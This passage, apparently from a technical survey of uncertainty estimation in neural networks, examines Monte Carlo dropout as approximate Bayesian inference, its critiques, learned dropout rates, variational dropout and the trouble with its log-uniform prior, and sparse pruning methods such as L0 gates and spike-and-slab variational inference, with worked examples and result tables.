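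The first term of the ELBO is the average fit over all possible masks. There are too many masks to try them all, but one fresh mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate, and ordinary dropout training already draws one. The second term is the KL divergence from the prior. For a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/l^2$ on each weight, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \approx \frac{p\,l^2}{2}\sum \|m\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

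This has the same form as weight decay. In regression with $N$ training examples and noise variance $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is called the precision, the training loss is half the mean squared error plus the weight decay. It matches the ELBO when

$$\lambda = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\tau}$$

The argument requires dropout before every layer of weights, since any layer without it has fixed weights and contributes no uncertainty. It also requires an approximation to the KL divergence, because the true divergence is infinite when $q$ puts all its probability on isolated points and the prior is continuous. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with a Gaussian with a tiny standard deviation $\sigma$, and derive the approximation for layers with many units. The constant term in the approximation still grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks, so they fix $\sigma$ at about the smallest value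 a computer can distinguish from zero.

The constant does not affect the fitted weights, but it makes the bound very loose. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, shows that choosing the prior's width by maximizing this ELBO can produce a prior so narrow that the data have no influence on the model. It suggests restricting the prior to numbers a computer can represent, which removes the divergence without changing the fitted weights.

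Even when every condition holds, $q$ can only be a distribution over one trained network and its masked copies, and the derivation does not show that any such distribution is close to the posterior.

### Settings at test time

To make a prediction, the user draws a new set of masks, runs the network, and repeats this $T$ times to get outputs $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$. The prediction is their average $\bar y$. In regression the variance is

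$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat y_t - \bar y)^2$$

The first term is the aleatoric part (noise), and the second is the epistemic part. In classification, the user averages the softmax outputs without adding a noise term, because each set of class probabilities already represents noise.

The training settings determine the noise term, since the precision is $\tau = p\,l^2/(2N\lambda)$. With $p = 0.8$, $l = 0.1$, $N = 1{,}000$ examples and weight decay $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, the precision is 4 and the noise variance is 0.25. Doubling $\lambda$ doubles the noise variance to 0.5, even though the data are no noisier. To avoid an arbitrary value, Gal and Ghahramani searched for the $\tau$ that gave the best likelihood on held-out data and computed the weight decay from it. Their noise term is the same for every input. Kendall and Gal later removed this limit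 by adding an output that predicts the noise.

Image networks often have dropout only before the last fully connected layer, as Gal and Ghahramani did in their test on digits. The layers before the dropout are then the same in every sample, so the spread of the predictions cannot include uncertainty about the features, as with the variational last layers in the previous section.

They used a dropout rate, $1-p$, of 0.5 for the digit classifier, 0.1 or 0.2 for networks with 1,024 units per layer, and 0.05 or 0.005 for networks with 50 units. *Deep Insights* recommends higher rates for larger networks. It also reports that networks with more weights than the task seems to need give better uncertainty estimates, with more spread far from the data.

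Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 forward passes to draw smooth plots and 100 for the digits, and found that 10 were enough for a reasonable estimate of the mean. The passes are independent, so they can run in parallel.

### The original experiments

Gal and Ghahramani first trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa and asked them to extrapolate. With dropout off at test time, the network confidently predicted an implausible value far beyond the data. With dropout on, the average prediction was no better, but the spread of a ReLU network's predictions was wide and kept growing with distance from the data. The spread for a network with tanh units, whose outputs level off, stayed bounded and was so small that the plot had to show eight standard deviations instead of two. The choice of unit therefore had a large effect on the reported uncertainty at the same distance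 from the data.

They then rotated an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the middle images, the ranges of the class scores overlapped across 100 passes, and the softmax output for a single class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

On ten small regression datasets, dropout had a better test likelihood than both Graves's variational method and probabilistic backpropagation, another approximate Bayesian method. For Boston house prices, the average log-likelihood was −2.46 for dropout, −2.90 for Graves's method and −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation. A network with the dropout rate set to zero scored −2.59 on the same data, so dropout did improve the score. But likelihood measures the whole prediction, including the noise term, which was tuned for likelihood, so it is weak evidence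 about the epistemic part.

The last experiment used the spread to make decisions. A simulated agent moved through a space in which red circles earned rewards and green ones cost points. Before each move it drew one dropout mask and took the action that the resulting network rated best, a strategy called Thompson sampling. It reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by making occasional random moves needed 175. After about 1,000 batches the dropout agent stopped improving. Gal and Ghahramani attributed this to dropout still randomly varying the agent's moves when it already had plenty of data.

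### Spread without a count of the data

A linear model shows why. Suppose that the fitted weights are 2 and 1, the input is $(1,1)$ and each weight survives with probability 0.8. The output is 3 if both weights survive, 2 or 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The variance is

$$p(1-p)\sum_i m_i^2 x_i^2 = 0.8 \times 0.2 \times (4+1) = 0.8$$

Many implementations divide the surviving weights by $p$ to keep the average output unchanged, which raises the variance to 1.25. Neither calculation uses the number of training examples, so if ten examples and ten million examples produce the same fitted weights, the dropout spread is the same for both, although an exact posterior would be far narrower with ten million.

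Ian Osband raised this objection in 2016, and in 2018 he, Aslanides and Cassirer stated it as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Copying every training example the same number of times leaves the average loss unchanged. If the dropout rate and the weight penalty are fixed, training therefore has the same best solution, and dropout gives the same distribution of predictions. An agent that relies on this distribution cannot tell whether it has seen a set of data once or many times. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", but it shows the problem with a dropout rate that does not depend on the data.

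One possible answer is that the weight-decay penalty should weaken as the data grow, because the derived formula for $\lambda$ contains $1/N$. This does not help in the one-weight model of the previous section, which has a standard normal prior and noise of variance 1. If all $N$ observations equal 2, the best value of $m$ is $2N/(N+1)$ at any dropout rate. As $N$ grows, the prior loses influence and $m$ rises towards 2. The spread, $p(1-p)m^2$, rises with it, so more data make the dropout network less certain.

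A wide network can adapt more during training than a narrow one. The training loss penalizes variation between masks, and a wide network can reduce that variation by dividing one function among many similar units, so that losing any one of them matters less. In the carbon dioxide experiment, networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started with different spreads and ended with almost the same one. Training can therefore partly offset a poor choice of rate, but the lemma still applies because it covers any architecture.

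### Learning the dropout rate

It is better to let the dropout rate fall as the data accumulate. A user can try several rates for each layer and keep the combination with the best held-out likelihood, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers, and a large vision network can take days to train for each one. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, instead learn each layer's rate $r$ by gradient descent, along with the weights.

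Learning the dropout rate $r$ requires including a term of the KL divergence that is constant, and so can be ignored, when the rate is fixed. For a layer with $K$ inputs, this term is $-K H(r)$, where $H(r) = -r\log r - (1-r)\log(1-r)$ is largest at $r = 0.5$. The prior therefore favours rates near 0.5, more strongly in layers with more inputs. Fitting the data usually lowers the rate towards zero, and this effect grows with the number of examples.

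A mask entry jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient with respect to $r$. Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth stand-in called the Concrete distribution. They draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, compute

$$z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

and multiply the unit's output by $1-z$. They set $t$ to 0.1. With a rate of 0.2, a draw of $u = 0.9$ gives $z = 0.9997$ and practically removes the unit, while $u = 0.5$ gives about one millionth and keeps it. The mask is almost always all or nothing, but it changes smoothly with $r$.

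In their main test, they generated points from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1 and trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The epistemic estimate also fell with more data, and the noise estimate approached the correct value of 1. When an agent learned to balance a pendulum on a cart, the dropout rates and the epistemic uncertainty both fell as it gathered experience, and it matched the reward of an earlier system with a hand-picked rate. This answers Osband's objection in its original form, since the spread now changes with the amount of data.

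The spread may still shrink at the wrong speed. Osband and colleagues note that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee on its rate of convergence or its error relative to exact Bayesian inference. The one-weight model shows how large the error can be. For observations of 2, the dropout rate that maximizes the ELBO is $1/(1+e^{2N^2/(N+1)})$, and the variances of the prediction, excluding noise, are as follows.

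| Observations | Exact posterior | Dropout, rate fixed at 0.2 | Dropout, learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.00000004 |

The exact variance falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, but the learned variance falls exponentially. Dropout can only set the weight to its fitted value or to zero. After ten observations of 2, zero is very implausible, so the learned rate gives it very little probability. Dropout then can't represent the remaining uncertainty about whether the weight is 1.7 or 1.9.

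Large networks seem to err in the other direction, because each unit matters little and the pull towards a dropout rate of 0.5 is strong. *Deep Insights* describes an earlier run of the straight-line experiment, in which the plotted epistemic standard deviation stays between roughly 0.6 and 1.1 as the dataset grows a thousandfold. For a straight-line fit, it would shrink by a factor of about 32. A flexible network has more to learn than a slope and an intercept, but 10,000 points on a single input should still determine the curve much more precisely than that. The two accounts also differ on the final dropout rates, with *Deep Insights* giving 0.1 to 0.2 in most layers and Gal and colleagues later reporting 0.2 to 0.4.

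A learned dropout rate also does not reliably improve predictions. On nine regression datasets, after an additional round of fitting the noise level, Concrete Dropout had a better test likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on four and a worse one on five. Without that extra round, it did better on only one. For road scenes, it raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 67.2% to 67.4% and improved calibration, but the main practical benefit was avoiding weeks of trial and error.

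*Deep Insights* offers a possible reason for the mixed results. In one set of networks, the dropout rates with a higher ELBO also gave a better test likelihood. But when Gal assumed noisier data, a rate of 0.5 had a higher ELBO than no dropout and predicted worse. One explanation in the chapter is that the dropout rate may be part of the model rather than the approximation. Changing the rate would then change the posterior that $q$ is supposed to match, so comparing ELBOs across rates would no longer show which approximation is closest.

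### A posterior made of 1,024 points

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, reached a similar view while questioning the method's popularity in medical imaging. They used a regression problem simple enough that the posterior can be computed exactly. The true function was a weighted sum of ten fixed bump-shaped curves, evenly spaced along the input, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the observations and gave every method this value, because dropout cannot fit the noise level itself.

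With ten weights, each either kept or removed, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible masks, so the dropout posterior contains exactly 1,024 functions. None of them was the true function, which therefore had zero probability under dropout. Le Folgoc and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the exact posterior to each approximation:

| Approximation | Divergence from the exact posterior |
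|---|---|
| Single best-fitting set of weights | infinite |
| Monte Carlo dropout | infinite |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 3.19 |
| Gaussian with one direction of correlation | 1.70 |
| Gaussian with ten directions of correlation | 0.84 |

This divergence is infinite whenever a continuous posterior is compared with an approximation that has a finite number of points, however well those points are placed. A deep ensemble would also give an infinite value, as would 1,024 draws from the exact posterior. The result shows that dropout does not match the posterior exactly, but it does not measure how good dropout's predictions are. The divergence is also the reverse of the one that variational inference minimizes.

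The stronger criticism is that training cannot place the points independently. It chooses only one list of weights, and the other 1,023 functions follow from it by deleting terms. In the two-weight example, the outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 come from keeping or removing weights, and an output of 0 has probability 0.04 however strong the evidence against it. Gal and Ghahramani had pointed out that the dropout distribution has many separate peaks and strong correlations between weights that share a unit, which a mean-field Gaussian lacks. Le Folgoc and colleagues reply that the peaks are an artefact of the design. They appear even when the exact posterior has a single peak, and when the posterior has several, dropout cannot move its peaks to match them.

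Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest reading dropout as a different Bayesian model, in which every weight has an on–off switch and the prior gives each switch a probability $p$ of being on. A full Bayesian treatment would update both the weights and the switches after seeing the data. Dropout instead finds one best value for each weight and draws the switches from their prior without updating them. On this reading, the outputs vary between runs because of a prior chosen before training, though the fitted weights affect how they vary. A possible remedy is to fit a separate probability for each switch.

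### Usefulness without a faithful posterior

One can accept these criticisms and still use dropout. A clinic that wants to send its most doubtful scans to a radiologist needs a score that ranks them well, whether or not the score comes from a posterior. Being closer to the posterior doesn't guarantee usefulness either. In the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the best available approximation did no better than a single network on corrupted photographs. Pim and Pryer (2026) take roughly this position in *Multi-Level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*. They acknowledge that dropout gives only an approximation and can be miscalibrated, but recommend it as a lightweight and practical way to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

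The defence is reasonable, but it removes the theoretical reason for calling the spread epistemic. Experiments then have to justify the name for each task and network. The spread may also rank inputs poorly. For a linear model, the dropout variance depends only on the squares of the inputs, so it is always the same at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. In the correlated example of the previous section, the exact variances at those two inputs differed by a factor of 19. Foong and colleagues proved a related limit for dropout networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, whose variance cannot be high between two inputs where it is low.

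### Cheaper sampling and a test on galaxies

Much recent work accepts the dropout distribution as it is and tries to sample it more efficiently. When the dropout variance is estimated from $T$ passes, Pim and Pryer give the sampling variance of that estimate as

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\mu_4 - \frac{T-3}{T-1}\,\mu_2^2\right)$$

where $\mu_2$ is the true dropout variance and $\mu_4$ is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean. In the two-weight example, where the true variance is 0.8, the standard error is 0.39 with 10 passes and 0.12 with 100.

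Pim and Pryer's method adapts multilevel Monte Carlo from the simulation of physical systems. The user picks increasing pass counts, such as 4, 16 and 64, and computes many rough estimates from 4 passes each. A smaller number of runs then estimates the average difference between a 4-pass and a 16-pass result, and even fewer runs estimate the difference between a 16-pass and a 64-pass result. The two results in each pair share their first masks, so the differences vary little and need few repetitions. Adding the average differences to the average rough estimate gives an unbiased result. On networks trained to solve differential equations, Pim and Pryer report lower sampling variance than single-level sampling for the same computation.

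How much computation a user saves depends on the baseline. If the passes are independent and require equal computation, no weighting of them estimates the mean more precisely than their plain average. Every estimate on the ladder approximates the mean and variance of the dropout distribution. Pim and Pryer state that the number of passes controls sampling error and computation, "not modelling bias". In the one-weight model with ten observations and a rate of 0.2, perfect sampling would give a variance of 0.53, while the exact posterior variance is 0.09.

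In *Predicting the Kinematics of the Cold Circumgalactic Medium from its Morphology*, Jennings, Bellinger and colleagues (2026) compared the spread with actual errors. They trained a network to infer how cold gas around a galaxy moves across the sky from a single image of the light its hydrogen emits. Telescopes cannot easily measure this sideways motion, so they used 182 simulated galaxies with known velocities and kept 28 for testing. They applied dropout only in the network's second half, at a rate of 0.128 found by an automatic search over training settings.

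The standard deviation across dropout runs had no significant correlation with the actual errors and was much smaller than them at every brightness. Brighter pixels had a larger standard deviation but tended to have smaller errors, so a user who trusted the pixels with the smallest standard deviation would have favoured the faint ones, where predictions were generally worse.

Jennings and colleagues attribute this to aleatoric uncertainty. One image from one direction does not determine the motion of the gas, so large errors would remain no matter how many galaxies the network trained on. Bright pixels are rarer in the training set, which could explain their larger epistemic uncertainty, but visible structure often surrounds them and makes the motion easier to infer. If this explanation is right, dropout worked as intended, and its epistemic score should not be expected to predict total error.

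The data fit a less favourable explanation equally well, that the dropout spread was too small or grew with the strength of the signal passing through the network. The linear formula gives some reason to suspect this, since its spread increases with the square of the input. Jennings and colleagues had no separate estimate of the noise or of the epistemic uncertainty, so they could not tell the explanations apart. They considered an ensemble, but it would have taken about 100 times as much computation with their code. Retraining on half of the galaxies would require less computation. If the errors barely changed, most of them would probably be aleatoric, but if they grew substantially where the dropout spread was small, the spread would be missing epistemic uncertainty.

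## Training the pruning probabilities

A fixed dropout rate treats every weight alike, regardless of how well the training data determine it. Several methods instead learn a separate amount of noise, or a separate removal probability, for each weight. Most come from compression research, which aims for a small network that still predicts accurately. A method can achieve this and still discard the variation between networks that an uncertainty estimate needs, so it matters what remains random after training.

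### Removing weights with a low signal-to-noise ratio

Mean-field variational inference already provides a criterion for choosing which weights to remove, the signal-to-noise ratio $|\mu|/\sigma$ of a weight's fitted mean to its standard deviation. A weight with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1 has a ratio of 0.1, so zero is about as plausible a value for it as the mean. In 2011, Graves deleted the weights with the lowest ratios, but never more than 11% of a network's weights. Blundell and colleagues applied the same rule to a digit classifier 20 times larger and could remove a much higher proportion.

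Later results mostly support the rule as a compression method. In *Bayesian Neural Networks at Scale* (2020), a digit classifier kept its accuracy until about 60% of the network had been pruned. *Bootstrap Your Own Variance* (2023) found that ranking by signal-to-noise ratio worked better than ranking by weight size, with no retraining in either case. But *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (2015) proposed a competing rule and reported that it worked better than the signal-to-noise ratio.

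The rule is riskier for uncertainty estimates. The corner pixels of handwritten digits are almost always black, so the training data barely constrain the weights attached to them. Those weights keep their prior distribution, with a mean near zero and a large standard deviation, and the rule deletes them early. This changes nothing on ordinary digits, because the weights multiply zeros. On an image with bright corners, random variation in these weights would have made the sampled networks disagree. After pruning, the mask is fixed and only the surviving weights vary, so the deleted weights can no longer cause that disagreement.

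Pruning can increase or decrease measured uncertainty. *Weight Pruning and Uncertainty in Radio Galaxy Classification* (2021) found that the total uncertainty and the aleatoric score both rose after pruning, while the epistemic score narrowed slightly. The images were no noisier than before, so the rise in the aleatoric score evidently came from the loss of weights. In *Bayesian Neural Networks at Scale*, the sampled probabilities for one digit clustered near 1 before pruning. After about 90% of the network was removed, they split into groups near 0 and 1, which would raise an epistemic score.

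In *Compact Bayesian Neural Networks via pruned MCMC sampling*, Deo, Sisson and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to posterior samples from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of sampling methods that includes HMC. They drew 50,000 samples for each of several networks with 32 to 1,852 parameters and computed every weight's mean and standard deviation. After setting the weakest weights to zero, they drew 1,000 more samples of the remaining weights. They also tried a rule based on $|\mu| + \sigma$, which keeps a weight with a small mean if its standard deviation is large.

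According to the abstract, the networks kept their performance with over 75% of their parameters removed. However, this result depends on the dataset. The table gives accuracy after signal-to-noise pruning and resampling.

| Dataset | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (4 classes) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 78.6% |
| Iris flowers | 98.0% | 97.2% | 84.8% |
| Ionosphere radar signals | 92.6% | 90.3% | 77.4% |

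Resampling mattered a great deal, since accuracy on Iris at 75% removal was only 69.3% without it. The signal-to-noise rule did better than the sum for classification. For regression at the highest pruning level, the sum did better on two of three problems and about equally well on the third.

After pruning, the remaining weights had narrower posterior distributions, which Deo and colleagues attribute to the removal of noisy or redundant parameters. But fixing some weights at zero will usually narrow the distributions of the others even if the wrong weights were removed, because the calculation treats the choice of mask as certain. The study measured prediction error but not calibration, so it cannot show whether the narrower distributions are justified.

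### Variational dropout

The 2015 paper by Kingma, Salimans and Welling that introduced the local reparameterization trick also made the dropout rate trainable. Their method, variational dropout, builds on Gaussian dropout, which multiplies a unit or weight by random noise with mean 1 and variance $\alpha$ instead of by zero or one. Gaussian dropout behaves much like ordinary dropout at a rate $r$ when $\alpha = r/(1-r)$. Applied to a weight with trained value $\mu$, the noise gives a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2 = \alpha\mu^2$, so

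$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}$$

which is one over the square of the signal-to-noise ratio.

The prior is log-uniform, meaning its density is proportional to $1/|w|$, so a weight is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 1 and 10. Under this prior, the KL term of the ELBO depends only on $\alpha$, so maximizing the ELBO with $\alpha$ fixed is exactly Gaussian dropout training. If $\alpha$ is trained too, the KL term pushes it towards more noise, while the likelihood term limits the noise wherever it would worsen the fit.

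Kingma and colleagues only allowed $\alpha \le 1$, a dropout rate of at most 0.5, because training became difficult with more noise. *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov, 2017) removed this limit and gave each weight its own $\alpha$. The difficulty came from writing the random weight as $\mu(1+\sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon)$. Its derivative with respect to $\mu$ is $1+\sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon$, which typically ranges from −3.5 to 5.5 when $\alpha = 20$. Molchanov and colleagues instead wrote the weight as $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ and trained $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately, which makes the derivative exactly 1. They also found an approximation to the KL term that is accurate to within 0.009 for every $\alpha$.

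If the network does not need a weight, training raises its $\alpha$ and shrinks $\mu$ so quickly that $\alpha\mu^2$ also approaches zero. The weight's distribution then collapses onto zero. Random training steps never bring the weight exactly to zero, so at test time Molchanov and colleagues delete every weight with $\log\alpha > 3$. This corresponds to $\alpha$ above about 20, a dropout rate above 0.95 and a signal-to-noise ratio below 0.22. This deletion step is Graves's rule again, but training has already pushed the unneeded weights towards zero, so deleting them usually does no harm and the network needs no retraining.

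After pruning, a small convolutional digit classifier kept 1 weight in 280, and its error fell from 0.80% to 0.75%. A fully connected one kept 1 in 68, and its error rose from 1.64% to 1.92%. On CIFAR-10, a network with 13 convolutional layers kept 1 in 48 and matched the original's 7.3% error. Large networks trained from a random start lost too many weights before they had learned anything useful, so the researchers started from trained networks. Phasing in the KL term is another option.

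They also trained networks on randomly assigned labels. Networks with ordinary dropout memorized the labels, but sparse variational dropout deleted every weight and gave the same prediction for every image. This is the right result, since random labels contain only aleatoric uncertainty. The experiment is weak evidence about the method's uncertainty estimates in general, because the study otherwise reported only accuracy and sparsity. In networks that keep some weights, a user can still sample from those weights' Gaussian distributions, but the deleted weights contribute nothing.

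### The trouble with the log-uniform prior

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) showed that variational dropout generally has no posterior to approximate. Its prior on each weight $w$ is proportional to $1/|w|$. The area under $1/|w|$ between 0.001 and 1 is 6.9, and it grows by 2.3 for each further factor of ten towards zero, without limit. The prior is therefore "improper", meaning that no rescaling can make its total area equal one. An improper prior can sometimes still give a proper posterior once it is multiplied by the likelihood. That fails here because a network with one weight at zero still assigns some probability to the training data, so the product of prior and likelihood also has infinite area near zero.

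Cutting off very small and very large weights makes the posterior finite, but the choice of cut-offs then determines its mean. Hron and colleagues examine a classifier with one weight and a single observation. If $\log|w|$ may range from −5 to 5, their formula gives a posterior mean of about 15. If it may range from −10 to 10, the mean is about 1,100. Widening the range in other ways can make the mean approach zero or any positive number. The limited precision of computer numbers therefore doesn't solve the problem, because changing the number format would change the result.

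The training objective remains well behaved, which may explain the good compression results. Hron and colleagues proved that its KL term depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio and increases with it. They therefore interpret the method as maximum likelihood with a penalty, like the lasso, a standard way of fitting sparse linear models. Under this interpretation, a weight's $\sigma$ measures how much noise the fit tolerates at the chosen penalty strength, not the width of a posterior, so the spread of the sampled predictions loses its usual Bayesian justification.

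Replacing the prior removes this problem. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) uses a two-level prior with a finite KL term. *Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks* (2020) describes a version in which each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and its own trainable variance. The best prior variance is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, and substituting it into the KL divergence gives

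$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

The penalty again depends only on $\alpha$ and falls as $\alpha$ grows, so it encourages sparsity in much the same way. But each weight now has its own prior, fitted to the data. Molchanov and colleagues had warned that fitting a prior to the data can cause overfitting, and considered their fixed prior an advantage.

Hron and colleagues also addressed the infinite KL divergence of ordinary dropout, described in the previous section. They proved that the two fixes Gal proposed lead to the same limiting objective, which they named the quasi-KL divergence. This objective does not bound the log evidence, which might explain why choosing a prior by maximizing the dropout ELBO works badly.

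### Giving a mask a gradient

Gaussian noise almost never makes a weight exactly zero, so each sampled network is still dense. A binary mask instead sets some weights to zero, keeping weight $i$ with probability $k_i$. The aim is to learn these probabilities by gradient descent.

A program can draw a mask entry by choosing $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeping the weight if $u < k_i$. With $u = 0.3$, it keeps the weight whether $k_i$ is 0.60 or 0.61, so the loss does not change and its gradient with respect to $k_i$ is zero. The average loss over all masks changes smoothly with $k_i$, but computing it exactly requires running the network with every possible mask, and 20 weights have more than a million.

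Concrete Dropout gets around this with a smooth stand-in for the binary entry, a relaxation that many papers call the Gumbel-Softmax. Its values come close to zero without reaching it. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, modified it to produce exact zeros. Their "hard concrete" distribution stretches the relaxed value $s$ to a slightly wider interval, from $\gamma < 0$ to $\zeta > 1$, and clips the result:

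$$z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma)\big)$$

If the interval runs from −0.1 to 1.1, $z$ is exactly 0 for every $s$ below 1/12 and exactly 1 for every $s$ above 11/12. Between these values, $z$ varies smoothly with $s$ and has a nonzero gradient.

The L0 norm of a network is its number of nonzero weights. Adding it to the loss would penalize a weight of 0.1 as much as a weight of 10, but a count has no useful gradient either. The hard concrete distribution supplies a smooth substitute, the probability that a gate is open:

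$$P(z \neq 0) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\log a - \beta \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the gate's trainable parameter and $\beta$ is the temperature. Summing over all gates gives the expected number of nonzero weights. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on this number, whose strength the user chooses. *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (2024) applies this method, using the randomness only during training to help find a good mask. At test time, it computes a single estimate of the sparse weights.

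### Probabilistic fine-tuning

Hayou, He and Dziugaite (2021), in *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning*, use trainable masks to improve ordinary pruning. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the full network.
2. Set initial keep probabilities with a standard pruning score, such as the size of each weight, or at random.
3. Draw masks with the Gumbel-Softmax and adjust both the keep probabilities and the weights to lower the average training loss.
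4. Keep the weights with the highest probabilities, up to the desired number, and delete the others permanently.
5. Train the remaining weights again.

They analysed the third step for linear regression with fixed weights. If the loss is half the mean squared error and $v_i$ is the average square of feature $i$, the expected loss under random masks is

$$\text{loss with the average weights } k_i w_i \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(k_i - k_i^2\big)\, w_i^2\, v_i$$

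Hayou and colleagues interpret the term $\tfrac12 k_i w_i^2 v_i$ as an L1 penalty, since it grows in proportion to the keep probability. It does not depend on the labels, and it pushes keep probabilities towards zero. Ordinary dropout, by contrast, acts on a linear model as an L2 penalty, which grows with the square of each weight. The full expression also contains $-\tfrac12 k_i^2 w_i^2 v_i$, which pushes keep probabilities up, and does so more strongly than the L1 penalty pushes them down once $k_i$ exceeds one half. Overall, the randomness pushes low probabilities towards 0 and high ones towards 1.

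For example, suppose a weight is 2, its input is 1 and the correct output is 1.2. If the network used the average weight, a keep probability of 0.6 would give no error. With a random mask, the squared error is 0.64 if the weight is kept and 1.44 if it is dropped, so the average error is lowest when the weight is always kept. In any network with independent masks, the average loss is linear in each keep probability when the others are held fixed, so some fixed mask of zeros and ones does at least as well as any random mixture. Minimizing the training loss alone therefore does not favor keeping the masks random. Any randomness left after the third step depends on when training stopped, and the probabilities cannot be read as degrees of belief about which weights the network needs.

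The method prunes well on small image tasks. On CIFAR-10, it made a 20-layer network about 1 percentage point more accurate on average than the standard methods did, and it helped most when very few weights remained. It takes at least as much computation as ordinary training, and Hayou and colleagues did not test it on large networks.

They also compared the masks before and after fine-tuning. The two masks shared about 93% of their weights when 60% of the network's weights were removed, but only about 3% when 95% were removed, which is no more than expected by chance. Yet fine-tuning from a random mask gave accuracy comparable to starting from a carefully chosen one. This suggests that many different masks fit the data about equally well. Disagreement among them could be a useful sign of epistemic uncertainty, but the fourth step keeps only one mask. Ensembles of pruned copies keep several,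 while a PAC-Bayes version of this method keeps the learned probabilities and draws a new mask for each prediction.

### Spike-and-slab variational inference

Adding a prior gives the mask a reason to stay random. Bai, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Efficient Variational Inference for Sparse Deep Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, use a spike-and-slab distribution, which sets a weight to exactly zero with some probability and otherwise draws it from a Gaussian. The prior keeps each weight with the same small probability $\pi$. The approximating distribution has a separate keep probability $k_i$, mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each weight. Training minimizes

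$$-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)] + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(k_i \,\|\, \pi\big) + \sum_i k_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_0^2)\big)$$

where the first KL divergence compares two coins with probabilities $k_i$ and $\pi$. The last term charges for a weight's Gaussian only in proportion to how often the weight is present. The network runs with exact binary masks, and the algorithm uses the Gumbel-Softmax only to compute gradients.

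Learning dropout rates can make the variance shrink too fast, and the slab corrects this. In the previous section's one-weight model, where every observation is 2, the variance of learned dropout fell to almost nothing after ten observations. With $\pi = 0.5$ and a standard normal slab, the spike-and-slab fit has a variance of 0.55 after one observation, 0.17 after five and 0.09 after ten. These are the exact posterior variances for this prior, because the exact posterior for a single weight is also a spike-and-slab distribution.

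Bai and colleagues prove a contraction theorem, which says that the approximating distribution concentrates around the true function as data accumulate. They measure the error of a network $f$ against the truth $f_0$ by the average over inputs of

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{(f(x) - f_0(x))^2}{8\sigma_\epsilon^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_\epsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is 0 for a perfect match and never exceeds 1. Suppose that a network with $s$ nonzero weights, out of a possible $T$, approximates the truth well. With $n$ observations, $p$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers and $N$ units per layer, the error is then of order

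$$\frac{s}{n}\Big[(L+1)\log N + \log\!\big(p\sqrt{n/s}\big)\Big]$$

apart from further logarithmic factors. The bound grows with the number of weights that the problem needs and with the depth of the network, while the width of the layers and the number of inputs enter only through logarithms. The user does not have to know $s$ in advance, but must set $\pi$ by a formula that makes it smaller than $1/T$.

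The theorem assumes a known noise level and describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, but it doesn't give usable constants. It covers the best distribution in the family, which gradient descent may not find. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the Gumbel-Softmax adds an error that the proof does not cover, though this error made little difference in a simple model. A distribution that concentrates around the truth can also have the wrong width at any given sample size, so contraction does not guarantee valid intervals.

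Their main simulation used 500 observations with 100 inputs each, and a small sparse network generated the outcomes. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, so the best achievable test error is about 1.

| Method | Test error | Irrelevant inputs selected | Coverage of 95% intervals | Weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike-and-slab | 1.00 | 0% | 96.4% | 2% |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 1.53 | 100% | 90.7% | 100% |
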